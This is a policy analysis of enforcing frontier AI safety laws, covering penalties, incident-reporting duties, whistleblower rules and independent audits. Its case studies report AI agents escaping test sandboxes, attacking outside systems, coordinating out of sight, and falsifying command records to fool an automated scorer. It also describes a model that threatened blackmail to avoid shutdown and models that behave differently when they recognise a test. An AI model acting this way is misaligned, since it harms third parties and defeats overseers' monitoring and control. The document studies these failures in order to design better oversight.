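| Always comply | 2,000 |
| Never comply | 1,500 |
| Comply in the strict group and violate in the lenient one | 877 |

The firm chooses the last policy and complies about 31% of the time, even though the expected fine is less than the cost of compliance in both groups. If good behaviour returned the firm to the lenient group only 10% of the time, this policy would cost 1,737 and the firm would never comply. The threat therefore depends on leniency towards firms that have improved.

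Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who played the firms for small sums of money. With the numbers above, the model predicts that students would always comply in the strict group and never in the lenient one. They complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one. As the model predicts, compliance also rose when it was cheaper and when it was more likely to earn a return to the lenient group, but the students responded less sharply than a perfectly calculating firm would. The model also has some support from a field study they cite of American pulp and paper mills, which found that regulators inspected a mill more often for three to six months after catching it in a violation.

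Other economists doubt that the paradox needs this explanation. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results depend heavily on every firm having the same compliance cost and the regulator knowing it. *Regulatory dealing* proposes that agencies overlook violations in one area in exchange for better compliance in another. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examined Norwegian records and found much less of a puzzle. Minor violations were common and Norway was lax about them, but serious violations were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment.

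Some of the reported compliance may not be real. Heyes warns that agencies count a plant as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. He cites a 1979 federal report which estimated that only 3% of the plants listed as fully compliant with American air pollution limits actually were. Similarly, the absence of penalties under an AI law would be weak evidence that developers were obeying it.

### Escalating sanctions

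The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made a related argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves to a warning if the firm doesn't cooperate, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of the firm's licence. It steps back down when the firm improves. Most cases should end near the bottom, because the firm knows that the penalties will get harsher if it doesn't cooperate. In their view, a regulator can start gently if it has a severe final sanction to back up its persuasion.

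Both theories apply only if the regulator deals with the same firms repeatedly. It would in frontier AI, because a handful of companies train the most capable models and each releases new ones often. Harrington's regulator divides firms into two groups to cover many of them with a small inspection budget, but an AI regulator with a few specialists could watch every frontier developer closely.

The regulator must also treat the firm worse after a breach and better after it improves. The AI statutes provide for little of either. The higher maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is still tiny for a large developer, and SB 53 gives the state only one sanction. The EU comes much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder, since the Commission's powers range from demanding documents to withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission could also give developers with good records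 less scrutiny, although the Act doesn't require this.

Both theories depend on the regulator being able to recognise good behaviour, which incomplete oversight makes less reliable. Harrington assumed that an inspection reveals whether a firm complies and that a firm willing to pay for compliance achieves it. Suppose instead that a firm in the strict group pays its 200 for compliance but complies only half the time, because its system sometimes breaks the rule anyway. It still pays some fines, and it escapes the strict group half as often. Its total expected cost rises from 877 to 1,638, more than the 1,500 it would pay if it never tried to comply. If the spending worked 70% of the time, the cost would be 1,268 and the firm would still try to comply.

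An AI regulator can reduce this problem by basing leniency on a developer's efforts rather than its results. It could return a developer to normal scrutiny once the developer had connected its monitors to every research run, even if an agent later escaped. But the regulator would then need enough expertise to distinguish a serious effort from one made for show.

### Evidence from pollution control

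Most evidence on weak penalties comes from pollution regulation, where regulators have inspected and fined plants for decades. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews this research, most of it on the EPA and American state agencies. Gray and Shimshack found that inspections and penalties substantially reduced later violations, both at the plants targeted and at others. Emissions also fell, so the plants did more than correct their paperwork.

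The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), a summary of their work, adds that a fine against one plant often influenced others nearby. Even plants already within the legal limits cut their emissions further. The simple formula doesn't predict this, since those plants had no penalty to avoid. They may have wanted a margin of safety in case of an accident or a wrongful fine, and an AI developer unsure of its own system could have the same motive.

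Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that an additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because a fine shows other plants that the regulator is willing to act. Frontier developers watch one another closely, so a first penalty against one of them might also change what the others expect. By the same logic, a regulator that publicly ignores a serious breach lowers the penalty that every firm expects.

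The effect on AI may be smaller. A plant manager can usually measure a discharge and knows which equipment would reduce it, so *d* is high. Heyes also cites a finding that 84% of water polluters were required by states to report on their own compliance, which gave regulators routine information. No comparable measurement exists for an agent's tendency to attack outside systems. The finding that fines change behaviour therefore transfers best to precautions that a developer fully controls, such as keeping logs or isolating a network.

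An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether more frequent inspections alone would help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its utilities but had too few inspectors for the number of polluting plants. The research network J-PAL's account of the design, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describes a sample of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to receive extra inspections and left 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group was due an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters. The regulator had no influence over which plants received the extra inspections.

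Inspections roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, since they uncovered fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator chose. Under the usual system, half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers used the experimental data to model the regulator's decisions, and they estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This estimate comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the small rise in compliance, which they observed directly.

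Only a few firms train frontier models, so an AI regulator would mainly have to choose which activities to inspect within each firm. A firm may run tens of thousands of agents at once, and a random sample of their transcripts would mostly show ordinary work. To find dangerous activity, officials would need to know which tests involved hacking, which models had reduced safeguards and which alerts staff had dismissed. They would start with less information than Gujarat's pollution regulator had. Duflo and colleagues found that even this regulator, though skilled at targeting, had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

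More recent research supports combining fines with other tools. *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a later survey that Shimshack co-wrote, concludes that inspections and sanctions deter violations but cannot explain all of firms' behaviour. *Building Better Compliance*, a comment on a study of American corporate crime, says the study's data suggest that larger fines are not enough. It argues that the law must also find ways to make corporate leaders and employees take compliance more seriously.

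### Sanctions that cost more than a fine

In the 2011 fiscal year, American companies paid $168 million in fines after EPA enforcement, according to The Regulatory Review. The same enforcement actions required them to invest about $19 billion in controlling pollution, more than 100 times as much. The threat of a fine may have mattered mainly because it came with an order to fix the problem. Courts also sentenced company managers to a combined 89 years in prison for environmental crimes, a penalty they cannot pass on to shareholders.

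An order to stop selling a product can cost a firm much more than a fine. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, $4 billion of it from the EU. Withdrawing from the EU for about eight weeks would cost it as much revenue as the maximum fine of $600 million. The developer would save some running costs, but customers who moved to a rival might never return.

A stop order also removes the gain from the breach. A firm that pays a fine can keep selling the model it released too early, and may regard the fine as the price of doing so. The authorities can also order a firm to withdraw a model without knowing how to make it safe or believing that the firm knows. Anthropic withdrew two models entirely after the American government's June 2026 order about foreign users, and a fine of a few million dollars would hardly have had that effect.

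The severity of these orders also makes authorities reluctant to use them. Businesses, hospitals and government departments may depend on a model, and withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the developer. If developers think no regulator would order a withdrawal, the threat adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. Smaller orders would be more credible, such as suspending one risky feature, stopping a firm from running agents with internet access until it had repaired its test environment, or delaying the next release. SB 53 does not authorise any of these smaller orders.

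A developer's reputation can suffer without an order from a regulator or court. Business customers may leave a developer whose agents seem out of control, engineers may refuse to work there, and investors may demand a larger return. A penalty of $1 million can contribute to such losses if the case reveals something that the public didn't know. But concern for reputation protects customers better than outsiders. A company that buys a coding agent will care a great deal whether the agent deletes its files, and perhaps much less whether the developer's research models attacked somebody else.

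OpenAI's revenue shows no sign that the company lost many customers after the attack on Hugging Face. Revenue had more than tripled since 2025, if Axios's unconfirmed figure is right. It might have grown faster without the attack, but a developer looking at those numbers would not conclude that customers punish such incidents severely.

### The race between developers

Competition increases the gain from a breach, which is the other side of Becker's comparison. Much of what a frontier developer gains by taking less care is time. A month of additional testing may cost little in salaries, but a rival can use that month to release its own model and win customers, who may then build their products on it. The gain from skipping a test therefore depends on what other developers do.

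Suppose two developers have each promised in their frameworks to spend a month on an outside review before release. If both wait, each loses $50 million in delayed sales. If only one waits, it loses $300 million because its customers move to the other. With a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty for skipping the review is $100,000 under SB 53's $1 million cap, so both developers skip it whatever they expect of each other. Under a $600 million maximum, the expected penalty is $60 million, and each developer will wait only if it expects the other to wait.

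In a race, a moderately strong law may therefore work well or badly depending on what developers believe about their rivals. Enforcement against one firm reassures the others that they can comply without losing out to rivals, which would reinforce the reputation effect that Shimshack and Ward found. The state could also raise the chance of punishment above 50%. The expected penalty would then exceed $300 million, and each developer would wait even if it expected the other to cheat.

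Harrington's model depends on firms caring how a regulator will treat them later, and a race makes them care less. In the example from Cason and Gangadharan, the firm values the next period at 90% of the present one. If it believed that the race would soon be decided and valued the next period at only 40%, complying in the strict group would cost 267 and never complying would cost 250, so the prospect of lighter inspections would no longer persuade it to comply.

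Competition can give firms a reason to comply. Cason and Gangadharan mention earlier research suggesting that a firm may comply to encourage stricter standards for the whole industry, which would raise its rivals' costs. A leading developer that already pays for outside reviews and extensive monitoring has a reason to want the state to impose the same expense on companies trying to catch up, and to report rivals that break the rules. But it can see only what they publish, so it is more likely to notice a missing document than an agent that escaped from a private test.

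## Do reporting duties work when a firm may not know what its system did?

A reporting duty lets the state learn about dangerous AI systems at little expense, because the developer collects the information and sends it in. But the state learns only what the developer has noticed. For the duty to work, somebody at the firm has to detect that something has gone wrong, recognise that it meets the legal definition and file a report in time, and the authority has to be able to use that report. If the firm never detects the event, it files no report and has usually broken no reporting rule.

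### From the event to the report

In late June 2026, some OpenAI staff traced an alert to a message board that the company's agents were using. The company's leaders did not know this when, shortly before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they treated a related failure as a security flaw. A report based on the leaders' diagnosis would have described a software problem and left out the agents' cooperation, no matter how well the law defined an incident.

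California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline depends on what counts as discovery. If OpenAI discovered the problem on 27 June, when staff traced the alert, the 15 days ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If it discovered the problem on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the break-in, it had until 4 August. A 72-hour deadline starting on 27 June would have ended on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A short deadline can therefore give the authorities a warning only if it starts with the first evidence of trouble and the law covers events that have not yet hurt anyone.

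Anthropic took longer to find its own cases. Kyla Guru, who manages its policy on cyber threats, described the search to two California Assembly committees on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. An outside partner that ran the tests had left internet access open, although the model was told in its instructions that it had none.

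Those breaches dated back to April, so a reporting deadline that runs from discovery could not have started until about three months later. Anthropic could find them because it had kept the logs, but it searched for this problem only after a competitor had gone public. One firm's disclosure can help another detect its own incidents, but not if the report stays in a confidential government file.

### Why the July attack fell below California's threshold

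Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in SB 53 require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". The July attack killed or injured nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

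Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow didn't explain which part of the definition the attack failed to meet, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't either.

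Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the fourth category element by element in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got around its restrictions to cheat on its test. But when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Arnold and Llerena also think the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, since it excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.

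The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers this type of attack, since it includes cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the attack was far too small to meet the law's threshold of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could argue that the attack showed only that its models had become more capable. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions.

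The case for reporting became stronger in August, when the outside investigators published evidence that some agents had falsified records of their commands. The agents did this to mislead an automated scorer, so a court would have to decide whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". It would also have to decide whether hundreds of agents breaking into a company together made a billion-dollar attack materially more likely. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the statute can be read in other ways.

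The evidence about the falsified records also came out on 26 August, three weeks after SB 53's latest possible deadline. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that outside specialists were helping the company review billions of agent actions. A developer in that position has to classify an incident before it knows the facts that determine the classification. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because a report is meant to produce such information.

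California's threshold is high partly because legislators chose to narrow the bill. Amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Senator Scott Wiener's office had described the bill as requiring reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". A reader of that description would have expected the bill to cover the July attack.

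SB 53 also applies only to frontier models. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, so the firm would not have had to report that model's actions even if somebody had been hurt. She suggested that lawmakers reconsider the computing threshold, since less capable models can also do dangerous things.

### Deadlines and triggers compared

New York and Illinois have shortened the reporting deadline without widening the definition of a critical safety incident. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three states define the term identically, so an event like the July attack would raise the same doubts in each.

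| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Three kinds of actual harm, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
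| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, with a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to reasonably believe an incident occurred", according to a summary of the act in National Law Review (2026). This makes it harder for a firm to delay a report by investigating until it is certain, but the period doesn't start if the firm has no such facts because it didn't look for them.

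The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering the July attack. A provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough. If the Code applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 25 July. But an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and the AI Act may not cover that model, so OpenAI could have disputed that the duty applied to it.

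The Code also commits providers to looking for incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports. In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect the attack to its own test. A firm that routinely checked such announcements against its test logs might have made the connection sooner.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that in early August the White House presented companies with a framework for the most powerful models, and that the final version had no process for public incident reporting.

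### What the authority receives

Even a timely report under SB 53 contains little information. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Whoever files the report can give those reasons only after working out what happened and comparing it with the legal definition.

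Officials trying to prevent a second attack would need to know much more. Arnold and Llerena list questions about how the developer detected the event, how long detection took, whether similar events had happened before, and what the developer will change before it restarts the test. The answers to the first three would have shown that OpenAI had seen warning signs since May. Under SB 53, the company could have filed a complete report without mentioning those signs.

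The public can also use the state's reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This gives the state a second way to learn about an attack, since a victim may notice it first, as Hugging Face did. But a victim usually can't tell which developer's model was responsible, or whether it was a frontier model at all. A state agency could help by matching victims' reports with developers' reports of agents that had left their test environments, but only if both kinds of event were reportable.

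It is unclear whether the portal has received any reports. When Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow about this at the August hearing, he said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but he gave no number. He also said that the office was still setting up procedures for responding to reports, seven months after the law took effect, and that what the state knew about the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosure.

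Voluntary disclosure gave California more detail than SB 53's form would have. Bauer-Kahan acknowledged that OpenAI's promised account would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under the law. But when disclosure is voluntary, the firm decides how much to disclose. Mission Local notes that OpenAI limited its outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May.

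### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's November 2026 lawsuit suggests how much can stay hidden under such a system. The state alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own research systems.

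These claims remain unproven, and OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out doesn't address the two figures. The figures also depend on what investigators and the company counted as a loss of control. An agent that reaches the internet during a test and does nothing there is very different from one that breaks into a company.

If the figures are right and the 27 public cases are among the 80, more than 50 incidents had not become public. OpenAI may still have complied with SB 53 in every case, because the law requires it to report a loss of control only if the event causes death or bodily injury or fits another reportable category. The state learned the figure of 80 by investigating the company after a public scandal, and full compliance with the reporting rules might not have revealed it.

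At least one case came to light through the press. Mission Local reports that agents hijacked a German website in May and that Reuters linked OpenAI to the incident in early September, about four months later. SB 53 did not require a report of that incident either.

### The incentive not to look

A duty that starts at discovery costs a careful firm more than a careless one. Suppose a developer has *N* reportable incidents a year and detects a share *s* of them. If each report costs the firm *R* in legal work, official scrutiny and lost business, the duty costs it

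*sNR*

a year. With ten incidents and a cost of $500,000 per report, a developer that detects 20% of them pays $1 million. One that detects 90% pays $4.5 million. Both have obeyed the law, and the second firm looks much more dangerous to anybody who compares the number of reports.

The calculation changes if the law also penalises a firm for incidents that it should have detected. Suppose an undetected incident comes to light in some other way with probability *v*, and the firm then pays a penalty *F*. The yearly cost becomes

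*N[sR + (1 – s)vF]*.

Detecting one more incident now adds *R* to the firm's costs but removes an expected penalty of *vF*, so looking harder saves money only if *vF* is larger than *R*. With a penalty of $1 million, the cap under SB 53, more than half of all undetected incidents would have to come out for looking harder to save the firm money. If only one in ten came out, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million.

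These formulas leave out other reasons developers have to look for incidents. OpenAI's agents took control of part of the company's cloud systems and could read its passwords, so OpenAI needed to detect this whatever the law required. No public evidence shows that a developer has switched off monitoring to avoid filing a report. But SB 53 has hardly tested that incentive, because so few events meet its definition of a reportable incident. If California broadened the definition and changed nothing else, developers would have more to report and a stronger incentive not to look.

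Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in duties to report risk assessments. If a firm must report only the assessments it carries out, and no rule sets a minimum for them, it has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. SB 53's regular summaries of the risks from internal use work this way.

### Making it pay to look

The most direct remedy is to require monitoring itself. A law could require a developer to monitor every training run and test in which agents use tools, keep the logs for a fixed period, and tell a named official about any agent that leaves its test environment. Inspectors could check whether the monitoring was running without having to prove what it would have found. OpenAI has itself called for SB 53 to require such monitoring, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

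The duty would have to set a standard for the monitoring, or a firm could comply with software that almost never raised an alarm. Regulators could check whether the standard was met by asking the developer to run its monitors on records of known incidents, as OpenAI did after the July attack. That would show whether the monitors recognise old problems, but it would be weaker evidence that they can detect new ones. The deadline for reporting a new problem would still depend on when somebody understood what had happened.

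Lawmakers could therefore start the reporting period when a developer should have known of an incident, and accept an incomplete first report. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send a brief notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with stopping the incident. They would base the duty on how much the government or the public could learn from an event, so it would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and security failures even when nobody was harmed. Under that test, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its staff saw in June.

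A wider duty would bring in many trivial reports, and the state would need experts to sort them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how to sort incident reports. Regular summaries could cover minor events, while a serious escape would need immediate notice.

Firms will report more if reporting is less of a burden to them. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that rules that unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry less informed about new kinds of failure. This is an argument for lowering *R* in the formulas above.

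Since the 1970s, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so the reports do not go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The ten days can run from when the pilot should have known about the violation, so ignorance does not extend the deadline indefinitely.

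A technical body with no power to fine could run an AI version of aviation's incident reporting and pass warnings to other developers without naming the source. Anthropic's search of its logs suggests that such warnings could be valuable. However, anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation, because thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, while only a few companies run tests with more than a thousand agents. Pilots also usually know what went wrong, while a developer may not, so a promise of leniency would bring in few reports unless developers also had a duty to monitor their systems.

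The leniency would also need limits. A firm that promptly reported an escape could pay a reduced penalty or none, but it should still have to compensate the victim and fix the problem. Its claim to leniency would be weaker if it had ignored earlier alerts, and the authorities would need access to its records to check whether it had.

### Employees as a second source

Employees can tell the state what a firm has noticed but not reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group wanted a stronger law, but events so far fit its prediction fairly well.

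Whistleblowers cannot reveal an incident that nobody at the firm has detected, but they could help with the kind of failure OpenAI had in May and June, when some staff knew about a problem and the people in charge did not. SB 53 requires an internal channel for covered employees to raise concerns anonymously. The firm must update the employee who raised a concern every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least every quarter (Luskin 2025, *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). Only two weeks passed between the June 2026 alert and the attack, so a quarterly report to the board could easily have come too late.

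SB 53 protects staff from retaliation only if they deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin points out that this excludes contractors, consultants and external auditors. An on-call engineer who traces an alert to a group of agents may therefore not be protected. Staff at an outside firm that runs a developer's tests, such as the firm that left the internet connection open in Anthropic's case, would not be protected either.

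The definition of an incident is also narrower here. The provisions Luskin quotes list only the harm-based categories, not the one about deceptive models. An employee whose only job was to catch models deceiving their developer would have to show that this work also addressed the risk of death, injury or another listed harm.

Protection also requires that the employee's disclosure concern a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Suppose an engineer had told the state in late June that OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages and probing the company's network. OpenAI had no duty to report this, so not reporting it would not have been a violation. To be protected, the engineer would have had to link the message board to a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The same threshold that exempts a firm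 from reporting an incident can therefore leave an employee who reports it unprotected.

Luskin contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law that protects people who report in good faith and sets no monetary threshold. She also notes that SB 53 provides for court orders and legal fees but doesn't specify back pay or compensation, which are typical in whistleblower law. An engineer who risks a well-paid job needs to know before speaking whether the law will replace the lost income. California could fix much of this by protecting anyone who works on a developer's systems, including contractors, when they report in good faith that an agent has exceeded what the developer authorised.

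## Can independent audits find what the developer has missed?

A firm and its employees can report only what somebody inside has noticed. In an independent audit, an outside body examines whether the firm meets a law, a standard or its own safety framework. The auditor could find more than the firm has, because it can read records that nobody at the firm has read and run tests that nobody there has tried. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outside researchers work inside their companies. But an auditor will find what the developer missed only if it examines the right thing, and it may not report what it finds if doing so would lose it business.

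### Documents, practices and behaviour

Auditors can examine a firm's documents, its practices or the behaviour of its models. Checking documents is the cheapest. The auditor reads the safety framework and transparency reports to see whether they cover what the law requires. This can reveal that a firm has no plan for agents that escape from a test, but even a complete plan does not show what the agents actually do.

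An audit of practices checks whether staff keep the commitments in the firm's documents. If an auditor had visited OpenAI in early July 2026, they might have asked for every recent security alert and the response to each. The list would have included the alert of 27 June about the agents' message board, and by asking a few questions the auditor would have learned that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about it. The auditor could have discovered this without understanding how the models worked.

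Only an audit of behaviour could tell a developer something new about the model itself. Outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on AI evaluation, added that results get less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to many interacting agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face.

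Even a perfect record in testing leaves room for rare failures. Suppose an auditor runs an agent 1,000 times and it never attacks an outside system. If the true rate of attacks were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be

*(1 – 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*,

so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. A developer that runs 20,000 agents could still expect up to 60 attacks. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful.

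Tests can exaggerate danger too. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", which is when a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the institute's complaint that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly. An auditor with that result would know that the model could blackmail someone, but not how likely it was to do so when a customer used it.

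### What made auditors honest in Gujarat

An auditor who finds a problem may prefer not to report it. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from Gujarat, India, where the researchers who studied pollution inspections also ran an experiment on private auditors.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and submits the results to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some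 auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
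- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible and were unlikely to interest the regulator. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and were more honest in the reformed one, so the change in incentives explains the improvement better than differences in the auditors' character do.

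The plants' average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings varied). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also give good reasons to think the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

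Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. A second engineer can expose a dishonest auditor by measuring the same chimney by the same method and comparing the numbers. A second AI auditor could check the first one's work on logs, alerts and test scores in much the same way. One difference is that an AI model may recognise a test. If it behaves well whenever it does, both auditors will honestly record the same misleading result, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem.

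The Gujarat regulator could also impose severe sanctions, and it often penalised violations when it had evidence of them. Honest auditors gave it information it could act on. They would be much less useful to an authority that could not impose severe sanctions or never did.

### Volkswagen and the limits of testing

The auditors' visits in Gujarat were scheduled in advance, so plants could run their pollution controls harder on the day. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same automatically, using software called a defeat device that recognised the official emissions test. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software relied on signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level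 of nitrogen oxides.

The official laboratory tests had missed the discrepancy for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, which helped only slightly. It admitted the truth after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an adequate explanation.

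Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for AI auditors, and the remedy is similar. Auditors should examine how a model behaves outside staged tests, for example by reading records of its work for the developer's own staff.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device used to cheat emissions tests, so an investigator could have found it in the source code or the company's emails, or heard about it from an employee. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can emerge from training without anyone programming it, and the developer may not know how much it affects the model's behaviour. No employee can confess to writing it, and a larger fine wouldn't deter a developer from something it hasn't noticed, although a fine could push it to look.

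The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Anyone can likewise test a released model without the developer's permission, but the research model behind most of the July attack ran only inside OpenAI. Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when their software detected a test, whereas OpenAI's agents behaved worse because they recognised that they were being tested. An auditor's test results can therefore understate or overstate the danger in real use.

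AI auditors have some advantages over the EPA's engineers. They can repeat a situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time to see which cues alter the model's behaviour. They can also read the model's written reasoning and study its internal computations. All of this depends on the developer's cooperation, at least for unreleased models.

### The audit rules in Illinois and California

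Illinois's SB 315 lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally required third-party audits, but SB 53 left them out. Their sponsor, Scott Wiener, predicted in February 2026 that such provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

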